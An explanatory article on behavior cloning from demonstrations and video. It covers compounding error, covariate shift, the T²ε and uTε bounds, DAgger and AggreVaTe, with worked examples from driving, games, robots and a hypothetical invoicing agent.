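# Compounding errors and covariate shift in policies cloned from human behavior and video

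## How a policy is cloned from demonstrations and from video

Behavior cloning is a machine learning method that trains a program to act by predicting what a human or other expert did next in recorded examples. Engineers have used it to steer cars, move robot arms, play video games and, more recently, operate computers. It needs no reward signal and no trial and error. Its best-known weakness arises because the program is trained on situations that the expert's behavior led to, but in use it faces situations that its own behavior leads to. A small mistake can put it in a situation the expert never encountered, where its predictions are less reliable and further mistakes are more likely. Researchers call this compounding error. Its severity varies greatly between settings, and much of the theory concerns why.

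### Policies, rollouts and the cloning objective

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions. For example, a policy might control an agent that copies figures from a spreadsheet into the invoice form of an accounting program. The agent's observations are frames of the screen, and its actions are key presses, clicks and small mouse movements. A rollout is a run in which the policy's own actions help determine what the agent observes next. It is a sequence o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, with one observation and one action at each step up to step T. The number of steps, T, is called the horizon. An agent that acts thirty times a second has a horizon of 18,000 steps in a ten-minute rollout.

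A demonstration has the same form, except that an expert chose the actions. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes a common way to collect demonstrations, in which a person controls the agent directly while software logs each observation and the person's action. Behavior cloning then splits these sequences into separate pairs (o, a) and fits a policy to them by ordinary supervised learning. For discrete actions, such as key presses, training minimizes the average of −ln π(a | o) over all the pairs, where π(a | o) is the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrated action. Each term is zero if that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, the usual loss is the squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated actions.

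Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, gives two conditions for the method to work, a good enough demonstrator and enough pairs. Neither these conditions nor the loss accounts for the situations that the policy's own actions will later create. The loss treats the pairs as independent, and Santana notes that this ignores the dependence between consecutive steps. This simplification does little harm in training, but in a rollout each action helps produce the next observation.

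### Why prediction error is a poor guide to performance

The natural way to check a cloned policy is to hold back some of the demonstrations and measure the per-step error, ε, which is how often the policy disagrees with the person in them. If every step of a rollout resembled the recordings, a policy with ε = 0.001 would make about εT = 18 mistakes in ten minutes of invoicing. This estimate no longer holds once a mistake changes what comes next, because later steps may not resemble the recordings.

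Suppose that one of the eighteen is a click that lands a few pixels below the "Save" button, on a small icon that opens a dialog for merging two supplier records. No recorded person ever opened this dialog. Someone who opened it by accident would almost certainly close it again. The policy will also respond, because a neural network computes an output for any image, but training constrained that output only on recorded screens. The policy may close the dialog, since the recordings contain other dialogs that people closed. It could equally press the highlighted button, which is often the right choice in a dialog, and merge two unrelated suppliers. Or it might carry on with the invoice and type the next figure into the dialog's search box. The held-out demonstrations give no direct evidence about which of these will happen, because the dialog appears in none of them.

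Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained varied networks to drive in a simulated town and compared each network's steering error on recorded driving with how well it drove. The two were only weakly correlated, and networks with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in driving performance. One reason the researchers suggest is that an average ignores the order in which errors occur. Random errors to the left and right make a car wobble around its lane, while a steady bias in one direction eventually causes a crash. Error measured on side-facing cameras correlated better with driving quality than error measured on the forward camera alone, plausibly because the side views are closer to what a car records once it starts to go off course. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still described it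 as unclear whether the usual tests on recorded data reflect performance on the road.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a low-cost robot arm picking up a ball and dropping it in a basket, then analyzed 930 rollouts on the real arm. The policy with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations succeeded in only 3 of its 110 rollouts. In 96% of those rollouts, the arm never left its rest pose. The held-out demonstrations could not contain this failure because the demonstrator always moved. The demonstrations did include an idle stretch before the first movement, and when Cowling removed it from the training data, success for comparable policies rose from 2 in 40 rollouts to 34 in 70.

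The ranking across policies calls for some caution because Cowling scored them over different numbers of future steps, and errors grow with distance into the future. But two policies scored over the same number of steps had almost equal errors at 200 demonstrations, yet one succeeded in 38% of rollouts and the other in 73%. Nearly all of the difference came from how often the arm started at all. Even four copies of a single policy, trained on the same 200 demonstrations from different random starting points, started in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts, although their held-out errors were within about 1% of each other.

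Held-out error is still somewhat informative. Within each kind of policy, more demonstrations brought lower error and more success, although error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did. For the policy that often failed to start, error predicted success well among the rollouts in which the arm moved. Held-out error therefore seems to measure how well a policy has learned the recorded part of a task.

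### How unlabeled video becomes training data

Cloning needs a record of actions, which most recordings of people at work lack. A screen recording on the internet shows the cursor moving and text appearing, but doesn't log the keys and buttons the person pressed. The usual remedy is an inverse dynamics model, which infers each action from the frames before and after it. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) describes an early version. The agent first acts at random and records what each action does. It uses this experience to train a model that infers actions from the changes they cause. The agent then uses the model to fill in the most likely action at each step of demonstrations that lack actions, and clones a policy from the completed demonstrations.

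Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, scaled the idea up at OpenAI, using videos of people playing the game Minecraft. They replaced the random exploration with paid players whose key presses and mouse movements they logged. The recipe then has three steps:

1. Train an inverse dynamics model on a small set of recordings with logged actions.
2. Run that model over a much larger collection of unlabeled video, so that every frame acquires an inferred action.
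3. Clone a policy from the newly labeled collection.

In this case the small set was 1,962 hours and the large one about 70,000. Standard Intelligence, a San Francisco company, followed the same steps for general computer use with its model FDM-1. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* reports 40,000 labeled hours and 11 million hours of video.

The recipe works because labeling an action is much easier than choosing one. An inverse dynamics model can use later frames, which a policy doesn't have when it acts. When the person in an invoicing video presses the keys for "copy", the screen may not change. A few seconds later the copied figure appears in the form, which makes the earlier key press obvious. A policy has to choose to copy before the figure appears, so it must predict what the person intends. Baker and colleagues found their inverse dynamics model about a hundred times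 more data-efficient than a policy cloned from the same labeled recordings, and further tests suggested that as little as 100 hours of labeled play might have been enough.

The Minecraft model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy and accounted for 97% of the variance in mouse movement, so the cloned policy learned partly from wrong labels. Those figures come from held-out recordings of the paid players, and accuracy could be lower on the strangers' web videos that the model was built to label. A more important limit is that labeling adds actions to the recorded situations but adds no new situations. Eleven million hours of screen recordings surely include many more accidents and recoveries than hired demonstrators would produce, but only the kinds of accidents that people have. If nobody in the recordings opened the merge dialog, even a perfect inverse dynamics model cannot supply an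 example of someone closing it.

A related family of methods uses no explicit labels at the video stage. In *Learning to Act without Actions*, Schmidt and Jiang (2023) train one network to compress the change between two frames into a short code, called a latent action, and a second network to predict the later frame from the earlier one and the code. They then clone a policy that outputs codes and use a small labeled set to translate the codes into real actions. The codes can also capture changes that the agent did not cause, as Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Video to Control*. *Flowing With Purpose* (2026) gives camera and background motion as examples.

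### An early case: the van that never left the middle of the road

ALVINN was a small neural network that drove a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. It took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, passed it through five hidden units, and produced a steering direction. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1988) trained the first version on simulated road images. A later version learned from a human driver in about five minutes, with the current camera image as input and the driver's current steering as the correct output.

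Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* identifies the flaw in this scheme. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the network never gets an example of steering back to it, although it will sometimes stray when it drives by itself. Pomerleau created the missing examples with software that shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in 25-centimeter steps, to show the road as the van would have recorded it from off course. The software also adjusted the driver's steering direction in each of these fourteen views to account for the shift. A companion paper, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, added small rotations. The trained networks drove on dirt tracks, bicycle paths and a two-lane highway at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Neither paper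 compares them with a network trained without the altered views, so the papers do not establish how much those views helped.

The trick depended on two pieces of knowledge that are rarely available. Pomerleau knew the camera's position relative to the ground, so he could use geometry to get a good approximation of the view from a meter to the left. A simple steering model then gave the right response, which was to steer toward the point on the road that the driver was already aiming at. Neither has an obvious counterpart in the accounting program. Shifting the pixels in a picture of the invoice form can't produce a picture of the merge dialog, and there is no formula for the correct next click. Someone would have to guess that the agent was going to end up in the merge dialog, then open it and show the agent what to do there.

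Some advocates of training AI on human video nevertheless expect a policy cloned from recordings of people to be safe in the sense that it will stay bounded and human-like, even in situations the recordings do not cover. Whether they are right depends on what the policy does once it is in such a situation. After the stray click, its next few actions could lead back to the invoice form or to screens even less like those the recorded people saw.

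## Covariate shift caused by the policy's own actions

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs while the correct response to each input stays the same. The merge dialog is an example because it appears in some of the rollouts but in none of the recordings. A person who opened it by accident would close it today, and would have done the same when the recordings were made.

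Let d\*(s) be the probability of finding the agent in situation s when the expert acts, and d(s) the same probability when the policy acts. Covariate shift occurs when d differs from d\* but the expert's choice in each situation stays the same. Training fits the policy to the expert's choices on average over d\*.

### Other reasons a cloned policy fails

Covariate shift is a different problem from too little data, which leaves a policy inaccurate even on the kinds of screen that people did reach and can be fixed with more recordings of the same kind. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a case that more recordings did not fix. A person drove a car around the track of a video game, and a linear model learned to predict the steering from the screen. When the model drove, it failed three or four times per lap. Its error on held-out driving was close to its training error, so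 it had not merely memorized its training examples. A linear model was also capable of the task, because with the same number of examples it soon drove almost without failure if a teacher labeled situations that the car had reached under the model's control (the idea behind the DAgger algorithm). Without such labels, no amount of recorded driving brought the failures down to that level.

Noisy labels are a separate problem from covariate shift. If an inverse dynamics model mislabels one key press as another, the policy learns a wrong response to a screen that appears in its training data.

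The correct response to a screen can also change, which statisticians call concept shift. Suppose the firm decides that a manager must approve invoices above $5,000 before anyone saves them. The screens look the same, but the correct click on some of them is now different. The recordings show the wrong action for those screens, whereas they show no action at all for the merge dialog.

Santana also discusses imperfect demonstrations under the heading of covariate shift, but by the strict definition they are a separate problem. A policy that copied a careless clerk perfectly would reach the same situations as the clerk, equally often, so it would do poor work without any covariate shift.

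### Novelty from the policy's mistakes and novelty from outside

The merge dialog is an example of self-caused novelty, an unfamiliar situation that the policy reached through its own earlier mistake. External novelty arises when the world, the task or the tools change. For example, a software update might move the "Save" button to the top of the form and change its color, so that the policy faces a screen that nobody in the recordings saw, even though it has made no mistake. Both cases can count as covariate shift because the expert's rule (close stray dialogs, click "Save" when the form is complete) has not changed.

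Copying the expert more accurately reduces the shift caused by the policy's own actions, but not the shift caused by changes to the software. A policy that matched the expert perfectly would never open the merge dialog by accident, but it would still encounter the redesigned form. The two kinds of shift can also occur together. After the update, the policy might click where "Save" used to be, hit some other control, and end up on a screen that a competent user of the new version would rarely see.

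Self-caused novelty is also harder to correct by reweighting, a standard remedy for covariate shift that gives extra weight to the training examples that will be common in use. Reweighting requires a sample of the inputs the model will meet. After a software update, the firm can collect one by recording the new screens for a day. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that when the policy causes the shift, its inputs depend on its earlier decisions, so retraining it makes the sample out of date. They propose alternating between running the policy in a simulator and retraining it. But their reweighting method needs demonstrations of every situation the policy will reach, and the training data has none of the merge dialog.

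The classical theory of compounding error covers unfamiliar states that the policy reaches through its own actions. It assumes that the environment responds to actions in the same way during the demonstrations and the rollout, so its guarantees no longer hold if a software update changes those responses.

### The T²ε bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage that self-caused novelty can do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it in this form:

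J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε

Here J(π) is the expected total cost when the policy acts for T steps, and J(π\*) is the same for the expert. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The cost might be 1 whenever the policy's action differs from the expert's, or whenever the invoice is in a bad state. As before, the per-step error ε is an average over situations the expert reached.

The proof compares the policy with an expert who starts from the same situation and has the same luck.

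1. Until the policy and the expert first choose different actions, they are in identical situations and pay identical costs.
2. A first disagreement at step t requires the expert to be in a situation where the policy disagrees. If the error rate is the same at every step, this has probability ε. Adding up the first t steps, the chance that the policy has departed from the expert by step t is at most tε.
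3. After a departure, the proof assumes the worst, which is that the policy pays 1 at every remaining step while the expert pays nothing. A departure therefore costs at most T.
4. The chance of a departure at any point in the rollout is at most Tε. Multiplying this by the largest cost of a departure gives T²ε.

The last step gives a loose bound if errors are spread evenly, because a late departure affects few remaining steps. Summing the remaining steps exactly gives εT(T + 1)/2, about half as much. The lecture notes *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, by Bagnell, Duisterhof and colleagues (2025), count only the steps after the mistake and get εT(T − 1)/2. All three expressions grow with the square of the horizon. The full T²ε is needed because errors may be concentrated at the start, where a departure affects the most steps.

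If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, every step would resemble the demonstrations and the expected number of mistakes would be Tε, as in the earlier estimate of 18 for the invoicing run. A post on the machine learning blog hunch.net, *What is the right form of modularity in structured prediction?*, makes the same calculation for a sequence of separate predictions. The calculation doesn't require the errors to be independent, because expected values add either way.

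The second factor of T comes from counting loss again at every step after the policy departs from the demonstrated behavior. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts the proof to tasks where the only loss is a single failure at the end, and obtains a bound of Tε. How fast the bound grows with T therefore depends partly on how loss is counted.

The bound is very weak for long tasks. In the ten-minute invoicing run, with T = 18,000 and ε = 0.001, T²ε is 324,000, although the total cost cannot exceed 18,000. The bound is informative only when Tε is below 1. To guarantee an extra cost of at most 180, or 1% of the steps, the policy would need an error rate of about one in 1.8 million, which at thirty actions a second is one disagreement in nearly 17 hours of recorded work. If mistakes did not spread, an error rate of one in a hundred would be enough.

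The outlook can be better than these figures suggest when the consequences of a mistake don't last for the whole task. Bagnell recommends reading T as an effective horizon, meaning how long those consequences can last. Suppose the agent handles twenty invoices of 900 steps each, and someone restarts the accounting program after every invoice. With ε = 0.00001, the bound for the full 18,000 steps is 3,240. Applied to each invoice separately, it is 8.1, or 162 for all twenty. The smaller total holds only if restarting undoes the effects of earlier mistakes, which it wouldn't if the agent had merged two supplier records.

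Wide coverage in the expert's behavior also helps. Spencer and colleagues define C as the largest value of d(s)/d\*(s) over all situations. If the policy reaches no situation more than five times as often as the expert does, C is at most 5, the error rate in the rollout is at most 5ε, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 5Tε. In the invoicing run, that limit would be 90 mistakes, compared with 18 without any shift. But if the policy can reach even one situation that is missing from the expert's behavior, such as the merge dialog, C is infinite and this guarantee doesn't improve on T²ε.

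### A task in which the bound is reached

Ross and Bagnell also constructed a task in which a cloned policy's total loss reaches the full T²ε, so nobody can prove a smaller bound from the same assumptions. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (Brantley, Sun and Henaff, 2020) describes the task, which has three situations and two actions. In the start situation, the expert's action leads to a familiar situation and the other action leads to a strange one. The expert spends the rest of the task in the familiar situation and never sees the strange one. Each action that differs from the expert's choice adds 1 to the loss.

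Suppose T = 100 and ε = 0.001, and a policy is always right in the familiar situation but wrong at the start with probability 0.1. The start is one step in a hundred of each demonstration, so the average error on the demonstrations is 0.1/100 = 0.001, which equals ε. If the policy also always picks the wrong action in the strange situation and stays there, one rollout in ten has a cost of 100, and the expected cost is 10, which equals T²ε.

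The demonstrations are as consistent with this behavior in the strange situation as they are with choosing at random there, which has an expected cost of about 5, or happening to choose correctly, which has an expected cost of 0.1. The last figure is Tε, the expected cost if mistakes did not spread. All three policies have the same error on held-out demonstrations, but their expected costs differ by a factor of up to a hundred. The strange situation isn't inherently difficult, since an expert placed in it would know what to do and would incur no cost.

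Brantley and colleagues simulated cloning on this task 500 times, with horizons of up to 500 steps and one, five or ten demonstrations. They drew each cloned policy at random from the policies that were plausible given the demonstrations. Cloning did well on average but very badly in some trials, especially with few demonstrations. So even on a task built to reach the bound, a typical policy stayed well below it.

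### Kääriäinen's sequence

An earlier example shows errors compounding without a disastrous first step. Kääriäinen (2006) considered a model that learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item. When the model runs by itself, it must use its own previous output instead. Ross and colleagues quote his formula for the expected number of mistakes over T steps:

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

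The formula fits an agent that should type figures alternately into a "net" column and a "tax" column, and chooses each column by looking at the one it used last. At each step it has a probability ε of slipping and using the same column again. After the first slip, it goes back to alternating but puts every figure in the wrong column until it slips again. The agent is therefore wrong at step t if it has slipped an odd number of times so far, which has probability (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2. Adding these probabilities for t = 1 to T gives the formula.

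With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the term (1 − 2ε)^(T+1) is 0.98^101 ≈ 0.130. The formula then gives an average of 50 − 0.870/0.04 + 0.5 ≈ 28.7 mistakes, compared with 1 if slips did not lead to further mistakes.

| Steps (T) | Expected mistakes if slips did not spread (Tε) | Expected mistakes in the example | Bound (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 | 10,000 |

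The number of mistakes grows nearly quadratically at first. Lengthening the task from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the mistakes by about 55. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies them by less than 17, because by then the agent is about as likely to be in the wrong column as in the right one. After that, it gets about half the steps wrong, and the bound is far above the number of steps in the task.

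This agent never sees an unfamiliar input. A last entry under "net" is as common in the recordings as a last entry under "tax", and the agent's slip rate stays at 1% throughout. The recordings never show a net figure next in line when the last entry was also under "net", but the agent cannot see this combination because it looks only at the column. The full situation has undergone covariate shift, but a check for strange-looking screens would not catch the problem because the agent's inputs are still ordinary and only the correct response to them has changed.

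Spencer and colleagues describe a similar loop in driving. A car that receives its own last action as an input may learn that braking usually follows braking. If it then brakes by mistake, that action becomes its next input and makes it more likely to keep braking.

### What the theorem leaves open

The T²ε bound holds in every environment that meets its assumptions, so it must cover the worst one. Bagnell's remark that T²ε mistakes are "the best we can hope for" is true of the guarantee but not of the typical outcome. Spencer and colleagues cloned policies from 25 demonstrations on each of seven standard simulated control tasks. In nearly every task, the clone's score was within the expert's normal range of variation. On a two-legged walking task, for example, it averaged 5,349 points against the expert's 5,496. The researchers think these benchmarks are too easy, because the cloned network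 can reproduce the expert almost exactly, and they cite self-driving cars as a setting where compounding error does occur in practice.

The bound also takes ε as given, so it doesn't show how many demonstrations are needed to reach a particular error rate. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) address this for tasks with a limited number of distinct situations, S. They show that a policy which copies the expert wherever it can has an expected extra cost of at most about ST² log(N)/N after N demonstrations. This still grows with the square of the horizon, T, though Foster, Block and Misra (2024) improved on that for some kinds of policy in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, with a different training loss and a new analysis.

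Spencer and colleagues restate the theorem with ε defined as the error rate in the policy's own rollouts. The expected number of disagreements is then exactly Tε, and ε already includes the effect of compounding. The original theorem uses the error rate in the expert's situations, which is the one that held-out demonstrations can estimate.

The theorem also does not predict which action will follow a departure. The proof assumes the maximum cost at every step from the first disagreement onward, even if the disagreement was harmless, such as pressing the Tab key where the recorded person clicked on the next field, or if the policy recovered a second later. The limit of 1 per step is an assumption about how costs are scaled and does not limit what the policy can do. After the stray click, a policy that closes the merge dialog and a policy that merges two suppliers can have the same ε, and therefore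 the same guarantee.

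## Recoverability and correction by an expert on call

The T²ε bound has to allow for mistakes that ruin the rest of the task. Ross and colleagues proved a smaller bound for tasks in which an expert could quickly correct any mistake. They also introduced DAgger, an algorithm that trains a policy to correct its own mistakes but needs an expert who can answer questions during training.

### What one mistake costs

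Recoverability, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the expected total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The increase is relative to the expert making that decision too, and u is the largest increase over all actions and all situations that the policy can reach. In symbols, Q(s, a) − Q(s, π\*(s)) ≤ u, where Q(s, a) is the expected total cost of taking action a in situation s and leaving the rest to the expert, and π\*(s) is the expert's action. A low u means that mistakes are easy to recover from.

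Suppose a car makes ten steering decisions a second for ten minutes, so T = 6,000, and each step off the road has a cost of 1. If the road has a grass verge, a competent driver who takes the wheel after a wrong turn might need two seconds to steer back. The mistake then adds about 20 to the total cost, so u is about 20. If the road runs along a cliff, the same wrong turn sends the car over the edge, and no driver can bring it back. A fall at the start adds 6,000, so u equals T. Because u is a maximum, one unfenced cliffside bend early in an otherwise safe route is enough to bring it close to T.

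The value of u also depends on how cost is defined. If the only cost is disagreeing with the expert, u is at most 1 even at the cliff, because no disagreement can occur after the expert takes over.

### The uTε bound

The smaller bound uses the policy's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself. Call this ε′, to keep it apart from ε, the error rate in situations the expert reached. (Ross and colleagues use the same letter for both.) The bound is

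J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTε′

The proof replaces the policy with the expert one step at a time, starting from the last step. At each stage, the policy acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest, so the policy does the whole task when t = T and the expert does when t = 0. Reducing t by one changes only who acts at step t. The policy still controls every earlier step, so the distribution of situations at step t is the same, and the expert still controls every later step. If the policy and the expert would choose the same action at step t, the expected cost doesn't change. If they would choose differently, the policy's choice adds at most u to the expected cost, by the definition of u. Giving step t to the expert therefore lowers the expected cost by at most u times the probability that the two disagree there. Over all T changes, these probabilities add up to Tε′, so the total reduction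 is at most uTε′.

Suppose a clerk could repair any mistake in the ten-minute invoicing run within a second, or 30 steps. If ε′ is 0.001, the extra cost is at most 30 × 18,000 × 0.001 = 540, or 3% of the steps. If some mistakes are irreversible and u equals T, the new bound is no more informative than T²ε.

But ε′ can be far higher than ε. In the three-situation task that reaches the T²ε bound, an expert who took over in the strange situation would incur no further cost, so u is 1. The policy in the numerical example had an error rate of 0.001 on the demonstrations but 0.1 in its own rollouts. The new bound is therefore 1 × 100 × 0.1 = 10, which equals the policy's expected cost. The low u did not help because the policy had never learned what the expert would do in the strange situation.

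Spencer and colleagues constructed three more small tasks that support the same conclusion. Cloning can accumulate a total error on the order of T²ε even if the expert needs only one step to recover. DAgger reduces the total error to the order of kTε if recovery takes k steps. If recovery is impossible, every method they considered can reach T²ε.

### The DAgger algorithm

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, lowers ε′ by collecting the expert's answers in the situations that the policy reaches. In its simplest form it has six steps:

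1. Record the expert doing the task, and clone a first policy from the recordings.
2. Run the current policy and record every situation it reaches.
3. Have the expert label each of these situations with the action they would take there.
4. Add the labeled situations to all the data from earlier rounds.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection, then return to step 2.
6. After a set number of rounds, keep the policy that performs best in a validation test.

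If the invoicing agent opens the merge dialog in the first round, a clerk later labels the recorded screen "close the dialog". The label comes too late to change that rollout, in which the agent may already have merged two suppliers, but the next policy learns from it. That policy may close the dialog and then make another mistake later, which the clerk labels in the following round.

In one variant, the expert makes a random share of the decisions during step 2, and the share shrinks from round to round. Early policies make many mistakes, and without this help they would spend much of their time in situations that later policies will never reach. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) still presents DAgger in its simple form as a main remedy for covariate shift, alongside methods that request help when the policy's confidence is low.

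### Why the process settles on a good policy

Each new policy reaches new situations, so it isn't obvious that repeating the rounds will ever produce a good policy. Ross and colleagues addressed this with a result from online learning, where in each round a learner must choose a prediction rule (here, a policy) before seeing the batch of examples it will be scored on. The learner's regret is its average error over all the rounds minus the average error of the single policy that would have done best on all the batches together. With a no-regret method, regret shrinks toward zero as the rounds continue, whatever the batches contain.

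DAgger scores each policy on a batch of situations that policy reached, so the score is the policy's own ε′. Suppose some policy of the chosen type would be wrong on only 1% of the pooled examples, and regret has fallen to 0.2%. The average ε′ over the rounds is then 1.2%, so at least one of the policies has an ε′ of 1.2% or less.

Training on all the data so far is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly that it is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. After many rounds, one more batch barely moves the lowest point, so a policy trained just before a batch arrives does almost as well on that batch as a policy trained with it included.

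Combining this with the uTε′ bound gives DAgger's guarantee. With enough data per round and a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, one of the policies has an extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the lowest error rate that any single policy of the chosen type achieves on the pooled data.

The guarantee is weak if no policy of that type can copy the expert in all the situations the rounds have produced, because ε_N is then large. It also requires an impractical number of rounds. With u = 30 and T = 18,000, uT is 540,000, whereas the experiments below use between 2 and 20 rounds. The policy also has to make its mistakes before the expert can label what follows them, which on the cliff road could mean driving off the cliff to collect the data.

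### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game similar to *Mario Kart*. A person drove around a track that floats in space, and a linear controller learned to steer from screen images shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. One lap supplied about 1,000 data points. As in Bagnell's account of a cloned driver, the plain clone kept failing no matter how many expert laps it learned from, because the laps were nearly alike and did not show how to recover. With one lap of training per round, DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and stopped falling after 15. SMILe, an earlier method that chooses at random among policies from different rounds, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. The task is closer to the road with the verge than to the cliff road, despite the drop, because the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track and the lap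 continues.

The second game was *Super Mario Bros.*, in which the player runs and jumps through a course of gaps, obstacles and enemies. The expert was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate the exact consequences of every move. It always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so it was never pressed against one. The clone often got stuck in that position, and more recordings of the expert did not help. DAgger's rollouts included these stuck positions, and its policies learned to get free.

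After 20 rounds of 5,000 data points each, Mario traveled an average of about 2,980 per stage with the simplest version of DAgger, where the average stage is roughly 4,250 long. He reached 3,030 with a version in which the expert's share of the decisions halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the simplest version collected too many near-identical examples of Mario stuck in one place, and that occasional help from the expert moved him on to more varied situations. Both averages are still well short of a full stage, on a difficulty setting that Ross and colleagues describe as fairly easy for an average human player.

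DAgger had a smaller effect in a test on handwriting. The program read words one letter at a time and used its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Training with the correct previous letter gave an accuracy of 83.6%, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. A program that ignored the previous letter reached 82%. An earlier guess changes only a small part of the next input, so the program's errors made its inputs only slightly unfamiliar and left DAgger little to correct.

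*DreamVLA* (2026) more recently tested whether DAgger's benefit comes from the expert's labels in the policy's own situations or just from extra data. Its neural network controlled simulated humanoid robots in four tasks. Three rounds of DAgger brought the training data to 800 runs, while a comparison policy learned from 800 successful runs by the expert alone. The DAgger policy succeeded in 54% of 100 rollouts on one task and 18% on another, and the comparison policy never succeeded on either. On the remaining two tasks, a policy cloned from only 200 runs already succeeded more than half the time, and DAgger's advantage over the comparison policy was 6 and 12 percentage points. With 100 rollouts per figure, differences of that size could be partly chance.

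### Weighing mistakes by their consequences

DAgger's training signal records only whether the policy and the expert agree, not how hard a mistake is to undo. A policy that pressed the Tab key ten times where the clerk would have clicked would therefore score worse than one that mistakenly merged two suppliers once.

Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give an extreme case. Once a car has gone over a cliff, the expert steers straight ahead, which is easy to copy. If staying on the road takes difficult steering, a policy that drives off immediately may agree with the expert more often than a policy that tries to stay on. A learner that maximizes agreement could therefore choose the worse policy. The uTε′ bound still holds, but u is so large that the bound is useless.

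Their alternative, AggreVaTe, measures the consequences of actions. It runs the current policy up to a randomly chosen moment, tries some action there, hands control to the expert for the rest of the task, and records the total cost from that moment on. Over many runs, the learner comes to prefer actions after which the expert can still finish at low cost. Sending the car over the cliff gets a very high cost, while putting a wheel on the grass gets a low one. With enough rounds and data, the extra cost of the resulting policy is at most T times the average cost per step of the mistakes that the best available policy cannot avoid. The bound needs no separate factor u because the error measure already includes the cost of each mistake.

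With AggreVaTe, the expert may have to finish a whole task to produce one data point, whereas DAgger gets a label for every step of a rollout. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and using AggreVaTe for refinement.

AggreVaTe can also fail when the expert is much more skilled than any policy the learner could adopt. Suppose a short road to the destination runs between two cliffs, and a longer road is safe. The expert drives the short road without difficulty, so the recorded costs favor it. A policy trained on those costs takes the short road and eventually drives off a cliff, although it could have driven the long road safely.

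Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) adapted AggreVaTe to neural networks in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*. The policy learns to minimize cost rather than just copy the expert, so it can outperform an imperfect expert, and it did in some of their simulated robot tasks. They note that AggreVaTe's no-regret analysis doesn't carry over to neural networks, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. DAgger's proof has the same gap, so the evidence that either method works for large networks is mainly experimental.

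### When asking the expert helps

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, being able to query the expert does not improve on cloning. Their worst case includes tasks in which a learner cannot recover from a mistake. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) reports that, even without assuming recoverability, a version of DAgger needs no more data than cloning. Foster and colleagues' improved guarantee for cloning narrows the gap between cloning and learning with expert queries, but it assumes a model that can match the expert exactly.

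Often the model can't reproduce everything the expert does. The linear controller in *Super Tux Kart*, for example, could hardly match a human driver in full. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that interaction has its clearest benefit in such cases. An expert's choices can be complicated in ways that do not affect the result, such as which of two equally good routes to take. It can be much easier to represent how well each action will turn out if the expert continues from there. Their algorithm, OVI, needs only a model that can represent these values, provided it can query the expert for actions in situations the learner reaches. They prove that such a model is not, in general, enough for a learner that has only recordings.

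In simulated control tasks, OVI outperformed both cloning and DAgger, with the largest lead when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. The result mostly shows what is possible in principle, since the guaranteed number of questions grows with at least the fifth power of the horizon.

### Corrections from people

Labeling is hard for a human expert in the original DAgger scheme, because the person has to say how they would steer while the policy steers, and so never feels the effect of their own choices. In a simulated driving task, *HG-DAgger* (2018) found that ordinary DAgger became unstable in later rounds, possibly because the apparent delay in the controls made the human labels worse. The paper's own variant, in which the person watches and takes over when the car is heading into danger, learned faster and more steadily, with fewer departures from the road and fewer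 collisions. People act more naturally when they are in control, but the data then lacks labels for the situations in which they chose not to step in, so DAgger's guarantee, which averages over all the situations the policy reaches, does not directly apply.

Robot developers now commonly use takeovers of this kind. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025) describes a Physical Intelligence system that maps camera images and a written instruction to arm movements. One of its tasks was to fold a flat cardboard sheet into a box, label it and stack it within ten minutes, a horizon of up to 30,000 steps at 50 control steps a second. Each of two training rounds used 600 trials without help and 360 with human corrections. After the second round, the robot completed about twice as many boxes per hour as at the start and succeeded at both folding and labeling about 90% of the time.

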